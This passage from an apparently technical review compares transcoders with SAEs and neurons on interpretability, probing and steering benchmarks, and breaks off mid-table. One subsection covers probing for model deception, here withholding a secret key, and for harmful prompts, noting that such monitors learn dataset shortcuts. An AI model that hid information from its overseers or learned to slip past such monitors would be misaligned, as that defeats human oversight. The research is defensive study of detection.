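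Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with neurons using a sort evaluation, a test that needs no written explanation. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is shown ten excerpts that activate feature A and ten that activate feature B, and must identify which feature a further excerpt belongs to. This is easy if each feature has one clear theme, but if a feature activates on unrelated text, the new excerpt may not resemble any of the examples.

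In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons were about as easy to interpret as Gemma Scope 2 transcoder features when the ten excerpts were those with the strongest activations. When the excerpts came from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse than transcoder features. So neurons are polysemantic, but much less so at their strongest activations.

This also explains the high score for the ten most active neurons in the test by Ye and colleagues. Keeping only ten neurons per token removes most of the weak activations, and so most of the text that is hard to explain. Sparsity doesn't always help so much, though. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues kept the 32 most active neurons in Gemma 2 9B and got a median fuzzing score of only 62 percent, compared with 73 percent for an SAE with 16,000 features. The case for training a transcoder to get readable features is fairly weak for anyone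 who works only with strong activations, but stronger for those who also need to interpret weak ones.

### Replacing features with their explanations

If the explanations were good enough, the encoder would be unnecessary, because one could compute the activations from the explanations alone. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* tries replacing the encoder this way in the skip transcoder on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. For each of the transcoder's 32,768 features, Llama 3 8B uses the explanation to predict how strongly the feature fires on the last token of a piece of text, on a scale from zero to ten. The 32 highest predictions, after a correction described below, go to the transcoder's decoder, and the result replaces the MLP layer's output. Doing this for 10,000 pieces of text took 327 million predictions.

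The experiment measures the damage by comparing Pythia with earlier versions of itself from training. With the real feature activations, the transcoder lowers Pythia's text prediction to about the level of a version trained on 25 percent of the data. With all the activations predicted from explanations, that figure falls to between 10 and 15 percent, which is about as much damage as setting the MLP layer's output to zero. Predicting "inactive" every time, without using the explanations, would have done only slightly worse.

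The reason is low specificity. Only 32 of the 32,768 features are active on a token, so if the predictor wrongly activated just 1 percent of the others, it would produce about 330 false activations, ten times the number of real ones. The actual specificity was around 80 percent, which means more than 6,000 false activations per token. In a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples, an explanation with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity scores 80 percent. That is about the average for skip transcoders in the table above, but such specificity is far too low for this purpose.

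The correction rescales each feature's predictions to match the distribution of its true activations. Most features are nearly always inactive, so this sets most predictions to zero, which removes many false activations but also many correct ones. Without the correction, the rewritten model performed as if it had barely been trained. A more accurate version of the correction brought the model above the zero baseline, so part of the failure comes from calibration rather than from the explanations. Llama 3 8B is also a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might predict activations more accurately from the same explanations.

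Explanations with high detection scores had better sensitivity and specificity, so the scores reflect the quality of the explanations to some extent. But replacing even a random subset of the features did more damage than zeroing them. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results, though it was at a different point in the model and had no skip connection, so the experiment can't be used to rank the two kinds of dictionary. The results show that current explanations are useful as labels for transcoder features but are far from able to replace them.

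### Feature absorption

Some features have exceptions that no short explanation would predict. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion". But if the "lion" feature's decoder direction also encodes that the word starts with L, the first feature doesn't need to fire, and the dictionary can use one fewer active feature without losing accuracy. Researchers call this feature absorption. The general feature then appears to mean "starts with L" but fails to fire on an arbitrary set of words that do.

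Sparsity creates the pressure toward absorption, and transcoders and SAEs are both trained to be sparse, so there is little theoretical reason to expect transcoders to avoid it. Paulo and colleagues found similar rates of absorption in both, though their results were noisy. Ye and colleagues measured a lower rate for the transcoder (0.025) than for the SAE (0.087), but the margins of error are larger than the difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that absorption does not appear in their transcoders by default, although some changes to the training can cause it.

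A low absorption rate is not always a good sign either. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the layer's own neurons had almost no absorption, and those of a randomly initialised model scored only 0.007. If a dictionary never learned a clean feature for "starts with L", the "lion" feature may have nothing to absorb.

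## Probing: finding concepts with a few features

Probing is a search for features that detect a concept people have already labelled in some text, such as positive sentiment. Automated interpretability goes in the other direction, from a feature to a description of it. Probing is closer to practical use because people who want to monitor a model usually know in advance what they are looking for.

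### How sparse probing works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of the text itself. In sparse probing, the classifier may use only a few features. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on labelled texts, some with the concept and some without, and record the activations of every feature.
2. For each feature, compute the average activation on the texts with the concept and on the texts without it. Keep the $k$ features whose two averages differ most.
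3. Train a logistic regression classifier on those $k$ features.
4. Test the classifier on held-out texts.

The selection score of feature $j$ and the output of the classifier are

$$s_j = \left|\,\bar f_j^{\,+} - \bar f_j^{\,-}\right|, \qquad P(\text{concept}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b - \sum_j w_j f_j\right)},$$

where $\bar f_j^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_j^{\,-}$ are the two averages, the sum covers only the $k$ chosen features, and training sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$.

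Suppose feature A averages 2.0 on positive reviews and 0.5 on negative ones, feature B averages 3.1 and 3.0, and feature C averages 0.1 and 0.9. Their selection scores are 1.5, 0.1 and 0.8, so a probe with $k = 2$ uses A and C. It leaves out B, the most active of the three, because B's average barely differs between the classes.

Researchers report either the probe's accuracy or its AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

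Keeping $k$ small makes this a test of the dictionary, because a classifier with thousands of features can often detect a concept by combining unrelated ones. A high score with one feature suggests that the dictionary has isolated the concept.

A text has many tokens, so researchers also have to choose which activations to use. SAEBench, the test suite that both Paulo and colleagues and Ye and colleagues used, combines each feature's activations across the whole text. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind that averages over tokens and has 35 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising a person's profession from a biography, the sentiment of a product review and the language of a text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) use only the last token. This choice can matter a lot for sparse features,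 because a feature that fires on "excellent" in the middle of a review affects the average but may not fire on the last token.

### What each dictionary has access to

Paulo and colleagues were surprised that their skip transcoders kept up with SAEs at probing. They had good reason to expect transcoders to do badly, because training rewards only features that help predict the MLP layer's output. If the residual stream contains the sentiment of a review but the layer doesn't use it, the layer's transcoder doesn't need a sentiment feature.

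But an MLP-output SAE may capture such a concept even less well, because information that the layer ignores may never reach its output. The transcoder's encoder at least receives a vector that contains the combined output of all earlier layers.

In the toy layer from earlier, either the SAE or the transcoder can do better, depending on the task. If the task is to tell Polish surnames from English ones, the SAE's features are identical for both, so a probe on them does no better than chance, while the transcoder has a feature that separates them. If the task is to detect surnames of either kind, the SAE's surname feature does it perfectly. With $k = 1$, the transcoder probe uses only the Polish feature. If half of the surnames are Polish, this feature fires on half of the positive examples and none of the negative ones, so its AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With $k = 2$, the probe can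 use both of the transcoder's surname features and matches the SAE.

A difference in probing scores between a transcoder and an MLP-output SAE may therefore come from their encoders reading different activations. An SAE trained on the layer's input would test this, but neither Paulo and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues included one in their probing tests. A residual-stream SAE would probably be the hardest for a transcoder to beat, because it is trained to reconstruct the whole stream. Transcoders and the layer's own neurons read the same input, so comparisons between them don't have this problem.

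### Transcoders against SAEs

Paulo and colleagues ran the SAEBench probing test on several layers of three models. The table gives averages over the layers for which they report both an SAE and a skip transcoder:

| Model | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder | Layers where the skip transcoder beat the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 67.1 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.0 | – | 72.2 | 4 of 7 |
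| Gemma 2 2B | 76.8 | – | 73.9 | 0 of 3 |

The paper describes performance as similar overall, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. On Pythia 160M, the skip transcoder did lead in later layers, by 3.3 points in layer 8 and 4.7 in layer 10. On Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE was ahead in layers 8 and 10 and the skip transcoder in layer 14. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE led by 0.9, 4.0 and 3.7 points in layers 10, 14 and 18. The skip transcoder's advantage shrinks and then reverses as the models get larger, much as its lead in fuzzing shrank. With no error margins and so few layers, this trend could be noise.

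The plain transcoder on Pythia beat the SAE in three layers and lost in the other three, so reading the layer's input made little difference there. The skip transcoder did better than the plain one in five of the six layers, even though the probe uses only the features, not the skip's output. This modestly supports the idea that a skip lets the features capture more informative patterns.

The Gemma results also show that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to probing performance. In those three layers, the SAEs gave better probes than the skip transcoders even though they explained only 17 to 21 percent of the variance, compared with 67 to 82 percent for the skip transcoders.

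Ye and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction for a plain transcoder in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Their results include the neurons of a randomly initialised model:

| Features available to the probe | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | – |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Neurons of a random model | 0.798 | 0.837 |

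The transcoder leads the SAE by 0.008, while the error margins on both are around 0.15. These margins largely reflect differences in difficulty between datasets. Since every method was tested on the same datasets, comparing the methods one dataset at a time would give a more precise answer, but this can't be done from the published averages.

The scores in the table should be compared with the random model's 0.798 as well as with guessing. If guessing scores 0.5, the random model beats it by 0.298, which is 84 percent of the transcoder's advantage of 0.354. A random network still preserves which words are in the text, as in the experiments of Heap and colleagues. Averaged over a text, a random neuron is something like a weighted word count, and word counts are strong evidence of a text's language or news topic. Ye and colleagues conclude that probes can pick up unintended signals in the data.

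Training therefore adds only 0.056 to the transcoder's score, 0.048 to the SAE's and 0.029 to the score for all the neurons. The transcoder's gain is almost twice that of the neurons, although their raw scores look close. The ten most active neurons score below the random baseline, but that baseline uses all the neurons, so the comparison is unfair to them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some components frozen at their random starting values were about as accurate as fully trained SAEs when each probe used one feature. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any given concept by chance. Such a match can hold on held-out text, so the final step of the procedure doesn't remove it. A wide dictionary therefore has an advantage in probing that is unrelated to what it has learned.

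### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Logistic regression on raw activations can detect a concept without a dictionary, and Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs improve on this. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, or whether one sentence logically implies another. Most of their experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and residual-stream SAEs with between 16,000 and a million features. The SAE probes could use 16 or 128 features.

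To imitate the choice a practitioner faces, Kantamneni and colleagues trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the raw activations for each task, picked the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its AUC on test data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. If SAEs were useful, the average test AUC should rise.

When SAE probes were added to the methods available for selection, one was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding them also brought no average improvement when class sizes were very unequal, or with as few as two training examples, where SAEs might be expected to help most because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs has less room to overfit. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when some of the labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed in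 kind from the training texts.

Using only the last token doesn't explain why the SAE probes rarely beat the baseline. When they could use each feature's maximum over the whole text, they beat the last-token baseline on 19.6 percent of tasks, up from 2.2 percent. But when the baseline could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens, the SAE probes beat it on just 8.7 percent.

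Label noise in real datasets doesn't seem to be the cause either. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic regression detected these features with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

None of these experiments includes a transcoder. But a transcoder also passes the activations through a sparse bottleneck, so it would be surprising if transcoders beat ordinary probes where SAEs did not.

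### Transcoders against neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same 113 tasks to compare transcoders with the neurons of the layers they imitate. As elsewhere in their work, each neuron counts as two features, one per sign. The table shows average AUCs with one and with 16 features, and the number of tasks on which each side won by more than 0.005 with one feature:

| Model | Neurons, $k=1$ | Transcoder, $k=1$ | Neurons, $k=16$ | Transcoder, $k=16$ | Tasks won (neurons–transcoder) |
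|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 | 79–15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 70–18 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 83–13 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | 0.819 | 0.909 | 0.890 | 79–15 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.785 | 0.886 | 0.859 | 80–15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.902 | 0.879 | 82–12 |
| Gemma 2 2B (skip) | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 | 87–8 |
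| Llama 3.2 1B (skip) | 0.861 | 0.817 | 0.906 | 0.887 | 83–6 |

Neurons score higher on all eight models. The gap is 0.03 to 0.07 with one feature and about half that or less with 16. A second set of averages in the paper puts the gap for Llama 3.1 8B at only 0.011, but neurons still score higher on every model. The gap is widest for the Gemma 2 2B skip transcoder, even though it gives the probe 131,072 features per layer to choose from, about seven times as many as the neurons do.

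Shabalin and Piotrowski's results call for some caution because, for each task, they report the layer with the best test score. This makes all the AUCs somewhat too high on both sides. They also describe the neurons as thresholded in one place and dense in another. The difference could be large, since accuracy fell from 0.827 to 0.768 when Ye and colleagues kept only ten neurons.

The scoring may favour the neurons if they were dense. Suppose a sparse feature fires on the last token of 60 percent of the texts with a concept and never fires on other texts. All the remaining texts tie at zero, so the AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A neuron that is always somewhat active can also reach 0.8 if it is more active on average when the concept is present. If its activations follow a bell curve in both classes, the averages need to be only 1.2 standard deviations apart. The sparse feature would be much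 more useful to a reader, because it is right every time it fires. This could also help explain why neurons score higher here while the transcoder was slightly ahead in SAEBench, which uses all the tokens.

### The bigram test

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that the few tasks transcoders won consistently involved detecting bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words such as "social security" or "prime factors", so they built a larger test with 1,500 bigrams. They chose bigrams that occur at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens of web text and whose words appear together far more often than chance would predict.

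Each phrase has 1,600 positive examples and 1,600 deliberately difficult negative ones. Half of the negative examples contain the second word without the first, and the other half contain the first without the second. For "social security", examples include "national security" and "social media". A feature that detects only the word "security" would separate "social security" from "social media" but not from "national security", so its AUC would be 0.75. An AUC much higher than that requires some information about the combination.

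Neurons seem to pass this test easily. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a mean AUC of 0.988 for them, which matches the figure for their probes with eight neurons. For each phrase, they then took the best single feature from the first six layers and looked up the web text that activates it most strongly. If the feature represents the phrase, that text should contain the phrase.

| Features | AUC by layer, $k=1$ | AUC by layer, $k=8$ | Top example contains the phrase |
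|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

On Qwen 3 4B, a single neuron distinguishes the phrase from its near misses with an AUC of about 0.95, but the text that activates it most strongly almost never contains the phrase. Both can be true because the probing dataset covers only a narrow selection of text. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 4 on "social security", 1 on "social media" and "national security", and 9 on recipes. Its AUC would be perfect because the dataset has no recipes, but anyone who used it to find mentions of social security in ordinary text would mostly find recipes.

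High probe accuracy shows that a feature carries information about a concept within one dataset, but not that the feature represents the concept or would detect it well elsewhere. The top-example check looks only at the strongest activation, so it would miss a phrase that is one of several things a neuron responds to. Still, these limitations probably don't account for the difference between 75.6 percent and zero, which is the clearest evidence in these experiments that transcoders can isolate specific concepts that single neurons do not.

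An ordinary TopK transcoder for the same Qwen model had an AUC similar to that of the transcoder in the table, but its top examples contained the phrase only 2.6 percent of the time. The transcoder in the table used Matryoshka training, in which a shorter list taken from the start of the dictionary must also reconstruct the layer's output by itself. The grouped neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B matched the phrase 20.1 percent of the time, nearly as often as the Matryoshka transcoder on Qwen. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons, roughly 90,000 per layer, into 128 groups and uses only a few groups on each token.

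Kantamneni and colleagues found similar mismatches in SAE features. One feature distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 but fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts more often end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, which dropped to 0.64 when the texts were in French, because the feature responds to the English words.

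In such cases, readable features can help explain why a probe works or fails. One SAE feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences disagreed with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and the labels often turned out to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this feature was more accurate than logistic regression. Ordinary probes could also reveal the faulty labels and the full stops, though, so the SAE was mostly just more convenient.

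### Probing for deception and harmful requests

Work in 2026 has begun to use transcoder features to detect behaviour that matters for safety, but it offers little evidence on whether they are better than the alternatives. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) picked out 112 features of Qwen3-4B by hand. "Deception" in their experiments means withholding a key that the model was told in the prompt to keep secret. The ten most common features were active on 55 to 95 percent of 100 such prompts. But the prompts all came from templates about hidden or secret words, so features for the topic of secrecy would be active just as often, whatever the model then did. Lim and colleagues did not train a classifier on held-out text or compare the features with an SAE or an ordinary probe.

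Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, include a probing baseline for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Linear probes on raw transcoder activations did worse than a score that also accounts for inactive features. A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt drives it or because other features keep it below its threshold. Its activation is zero in both cases, so a probe that uses only activations can't tell them apart. The experiment doesn't compare transcoders with SAEs, so it can't show which loses more of this information.

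Other researchers train classifiers on the connections between features instead of the features' activations. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier on the structure of attribution graphs to predict whether a step of reasoning is correct. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares similar measurements for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers from Gemma 3 4B. In hallucinated answers, the single most active feature made up a slightly larger share of the total activation, but the differences were small.

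Such detectors are especially prone to learning dataset shortcuts, because harmful and harmless prompts often come from different collections with different styles. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that classifiers for malicious prompts learn these shortcuts even when they use SAE features. A transcoder probe would need testing on collections not used in its training before anyone could rely on it as a monitor.

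## Steering and removing concepts

Steering changes a model's features, whereas probing only reads them. A researcher adds, clamps or removes a feature's direction while the model runs to change what it writes. The aim may be to add a concept, such as a more cheerful tone, or to remove one, such as knowledge of dangerous biology. Transcoders are about as easy to use as SAEs for adding a concept, but they are at a disadvantage in removing one because of where they sit in the model.

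### What an edit changes

Suppose feature $i$ has activation $a$ on some token, and a researcher sets it to $c$ instead. The decoder adds up its directions, so the other terms stay as they were, and the MLP layer's output changes by

$$\Delta y = (c - a)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. Setting $c$ to zero removes the feature, which researchers call ablation, and a large $c$ amplifies it. The skip connection plays no part, because its output depends only on the layer's input.

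An edit to an SAE feature has the same form. Adding a fixed amount of a feature on every token means adding a fixed vector, and the effect is the same whether that vector came from a transcoder, an SAE or an average of activations. The dictionaries differ in which vectors they provide and in when their features fire. The timing matters for edits such as ablation that have no effect where the feature is inactive.

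In the toy layer, ablating the "Polish surname" transcoder feature removes the surname marker from Polish surnames but not from English ones. The SAE has one surname feature for both, so ablating it removes the marker from both. The transcoder therefore allows a more selective edit here. Despite its label, though, amplifying the Polish surname feature only adds more of the general surname marker, as amplifying the SAE's feature would, and doesn't make anything more Polish.

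Researchers also have to decide whether to add back the error term, the part of the real activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If they add it back, the edited output is $y + (c-a)\,d_i$, and only the chosen feature has changed. If they leave it out, the output is $\hat{y} + (c-a)\,d_i$, so the reconstruction error affects every token, even where the edit does nothing. Adding it back limits the damage, but it also restores any part of the concept that the dictionary missed.

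### Why removal is harder

A transcoder feature controls only part of what its own layer writes. By the middle of a model, earlier layers may have written the same concept into the residual stream many times.

Suppose the stream already contains 5 units of a concept, measured along a single direction, and the MLP layer writes another 1.5. The total after the layer is 6.5. In a skip transcoder, a feature might account for 1.0 of the layer's 1.5 units, the skip connection for 0.3 and the error term for 0.2. The table compares several ways of removing the concept, assuming that the researcher adds the error term back:

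| Edit | Units removed | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the skip transcoder's feature | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Ablate an MLP-output SAE feature that captures 1.3 units | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Delete the MLP layer's whole output | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Ablate a residual-stream SAE feature that captures 6.0 units | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The transcoder removes about 15 percent of the concept. Even a perfect transcoder couldn't reduce it below 5 units by ablation, and neither could an MLP-output SAE. The main obstacle is therefore where the ablation is applied rather than the type of dictionary. A skip connection makes removal slightly worse because it carries part of the concept along a path that no feature controls.

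Giving the feature a negative activation, −5.5 in this case, could cancel the remaining units. But on a token where the stream contained only 1 unit before the layer, and everything else was the same, that setting would leave −4 units, a strong push in the opposite direction. Choosing the right amount for each token requires measuring the concept in the stream, and anyone who can do that can subtract it directly without a dictionary.

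Converting a skip transcoder into a residual stream transcoder doesn't help, because the 5 units pass through the enlarged skip connection and the features still control only 1.0 unit.

Editing many layers at once might help. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. They grouped features in neighbouring layers whose activations rise and fall together over a prompt. One group stood for China, for example, and another for capital cities. Ablating the China group and amplifying a Nigeria group made the model answer "Abuja" when asked for the capital of China.

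On questions about countries, swapping one country for another in this way produced the intended wrong answer 96 percent of the time. Swapping both the country and the kind of fact worked 90 percent of the time. The method was much less reliable on tasks that involved changing a verb's form, for instance into the past tense, where swapping one verb for another worked 48 percent of the time.

In an appendix, Deng and colleagues repeated the ablations with transcoders. Removing the top features had little effect on the model's outputs, which they attribute partly to the error term. This result is expected, because attention layers and the original token embedding also write to the residual stream, and MLP transcoders don't control those contributions.

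### The benchmarks that Paulo and colleagues left out

Paulo and colleagues ran only part of SAEBench on their transcoders. They expected transcoder features to be usable for steering, but they could not adapt the tests for unlearning and concept erasure, because those tests require the features to contain all the information at a position in the residual stream.

The goal of the unlearning test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is to make a model forget dangerous biology. The test selects features that fire often on a corpus of such biology and rarely on Wikipedia text, then sets them to a large negative value whenever they fire. The score depends on how far the model's accuracy falls on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, counting only settings that leave accuracy on unrelated subjects almost unchanged.

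Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is one of the two erasure tests. It starts by training a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. The test then ablates the features most closely linked to gender and measures the classifier on balanced data, where gender is no help:

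$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{ablated}} - A_{\mathrm{biased}}}{A_{\mathrm{ideal}} - A_{\mathrm{biased}}}.$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{biased}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\mathrm{ablated}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\mathrm{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 60, 66 and 95 percent, SCR is 6/35, or about 0.17.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. It trains a separate classifier for each of, say, five professions, then ablates the features most important to one classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others. If ablating the features for "dentist" lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the others' by 2 on average, TPP is 0.10.

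Both erasure tests set features to zero, so they succeed only if the chosen features contain nearly all of the concept. A transcoder applied to the residual stream after an MLP layer would fail even if its features were perfect. In the example above, at least 5 of the 6.5 units would still be available to the gender classifier.

The argument is weaker for the unlearning test. The large negative values it uses can counteract what is already in the stream, so one could run it with a transcoder. But a poor score would be hard to interpret, because the features might be bad or the layer might write little of the relevant knowledge to the stream. The choice of layer matters a great deal even for residual-stream SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found unlearning scores close to zero at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, whatever the dictionary size.

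### SCR, TPP and RAVEL on one MLP layer

Ye and colleagues ran SCR and TPP on dictionaries for a single MLP layer, including a transcoder. They also ran RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about something without affecting the others.

In the version of RAVEL that SAEBench uses, the model processes prompts about two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo. A learned mask selects the features that seem to encode a city's country. The test copies Tokyo's values for those features onto the token for Paris, and the model then completes the prompt. Ideally, its output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The causality score (called "cause" in some papers) is the share of edits that change the target fact as intended, and the isolation score is the share of other facts that stay the same.

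The table shows the results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with 20 ablated features for SCR. The margins are two standard errors.

| Features | SCR | RAVEL isolation | RAVEL causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.170 ± 0.191 | 0.985 ± 0.027 | 0.002 ± 0.006 |
| Transcoder | 0.104 ± 0.178 | 0.940 ± 0.040 | 0.010 ± 0.017 |
| All neurons | 0.041 ± 0.094 | 0.952 ± 0.035 | 0.012 ± 0.021 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.045 ± 0.105 | 0.943 ± 0.039 | 0.009 ± 0.015 |
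| Neurons of a random model | 0.004 ± 0.022 | – | – |

On SCR, the SAE scores 0.066 higher than the transcoder, but each score has a margin of error of almost 0.2, so neither is clearly different from zero. The test may also not suit a transcoder well. Ye and colleagues loaded the transcoder's weights into SAEBench's code for JumpReLU SAEs, which read and write the same vector. They don't explain how they handled the transcoder, which reads one vector and writes another.

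They warn that SCR and TPP are unstable. SCR ranges from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many features the test ablates. TPP varies even more, and one type of SAE scored under 0.1 with two features ablated and over 0.4 with fifty.

Chanin (2026) goes further in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concludes that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 50 ablated features, TPP averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, so a large part of any difference between two dictionaries could be noise. Chanin also tracked the scores of four SAEs during training. With 500 ablated features, both scores fell, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. At the more usual setting of ten features, SCR still fell for two of the four. Karvonen and colleagues had also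 found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the real one, though they caution against comparing TPP across models.

The SAE's lead on SCR is therefore very weak evidence that SAEs are better at erasing concepts.

### Reading the RAVEL scores

Ye and colleagues give RAVEL more weight because its results were more consistent. The downward arrow beside causality in their table, which indicates that lower is better, seems to be a mistake. Their text defines the score as the probability that an edit succeeds, and *RAVEL* (2024), which introduced the test, treats 1 as the ideal value for both scores. So the transcoder's causality score of 0.010 is nominally better than the SAE's 0.002.

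Both methods failed in practice. The transcoder changed the target fact about once in a hundred attempts, and the SAE about once in five hundred. Their high isolation scores don't make up for this, because an edit that does nothing also leaves every other fact intact. SAEBench averages the isolation score with the score for changing the target fact, so doing nothing would score $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$, which is higher than both the SAE (0.494) and the transcoder (0.475).

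Residual-stream SAEs score far higher on causality on the same model. In Chanin's tests, one at layer 12 had a causality score of 0.676. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.698 for another SAE at that layer, with an isolation score of 0.736. Isolation is lower than for the MLP dictionaries because these edits have an effect, and some of it extends to other facts.

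The neurons scored only 0.012, even though the complete set reproduces the MLP layer's output exactly and the mask could in principle have swapped all of it for Tokyo's. Poor features therefore can't be the main reason for the gap. By layer 13, earlier layers have presumably written most of the model's information about Paris into the residual stream, and changing one more layer's contribution isn't enough to override it. RAVEL at a single MLP layer is therefore weak evidence about whether transcoder features or SAE features are cleaner. A fairer comparison would edit the MLP outputs of many layers together, or use facts that the chosen layer is known to supply.

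### Choosing features by their effect

Adding a concept doesn't have this problem, because a large enough edit at one layer can outweigh what is already in the residual stream. But there are simpler ways to add a concept than using a dictionary.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods for getting Gemma 2 models to work a given concept into their answers. A language model judges whether the concept appears, whether the answer still follows the instruction and whether the text is fluent. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive, and even steering with a difference in means (the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it) worked better overall.

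The SAEs may have done badly partly because the benchmark chose their features by written descriptions, which usually come from the text on which a feature fires. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* that this text is the wrong guide for choosing features to steer with. They give each feature an input score, for how well its top tokens describe the text that activates it, and an output score, for how strongly amplifying it promotes those same tokens. Few features score highly on both. Discarding features with low output scores improved SAE steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods that train on labelled examples.

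This matters for transcoders because their best-supported advantage, a higher automated interpretability score, also depends only on when a feature fires. A transcoder feature's trigger and effect can differ, as with the year features in GPT2-small, so choosing features by output score should be at least as important for transcoders as for SAEs. Arad and colleagues tested only SAEs, however.

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026) tests whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering, using 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models. It ranks the SAEs by interpretability score and by AxBench steering score, then compares the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of SAEs, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. Tau was about 0.3, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in roughly 65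 percent of pairs.

The weak link between interpretability and steering disappeared, with tau falling to about zero, when the researchers steered only with features that strongly change the model's next-token predictions. If the same holds for transcoders, their higher interpretability scores are only a slight reason to expect better steering, and no reason once someone has selected features by their effect on these predictions.

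### Steering with the same overall shift

Comparing two dictionaries on steering also requires a fair choice of strength. Amplifying a feature by 10 can be a small change in one dictionary and a large one in another, and a stronger edit usually produces both more of the concept and more damage.

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) compare methods at strengths that change the model's predictions by the same amount. They adjust each method's strength until the average KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions reaches 0.05 nats per token, then measure how far the output has moved towards the target.

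Their experiments include SAEs and transcoders, and they come closest to a direct steering contest between the two. For sentiment, the steering vector in feature space is the average activation of each feature on positive sentences minus its average on negative ones. They add this vector at every layer while the model writes 50 tokens, and a separate classifier rates the sentiment of the result. The table shows the average change in the probability of positive sentiment, over steering in both directions:

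| Model | SAE | TopK SAE | Transcoder | Sparse-to-sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
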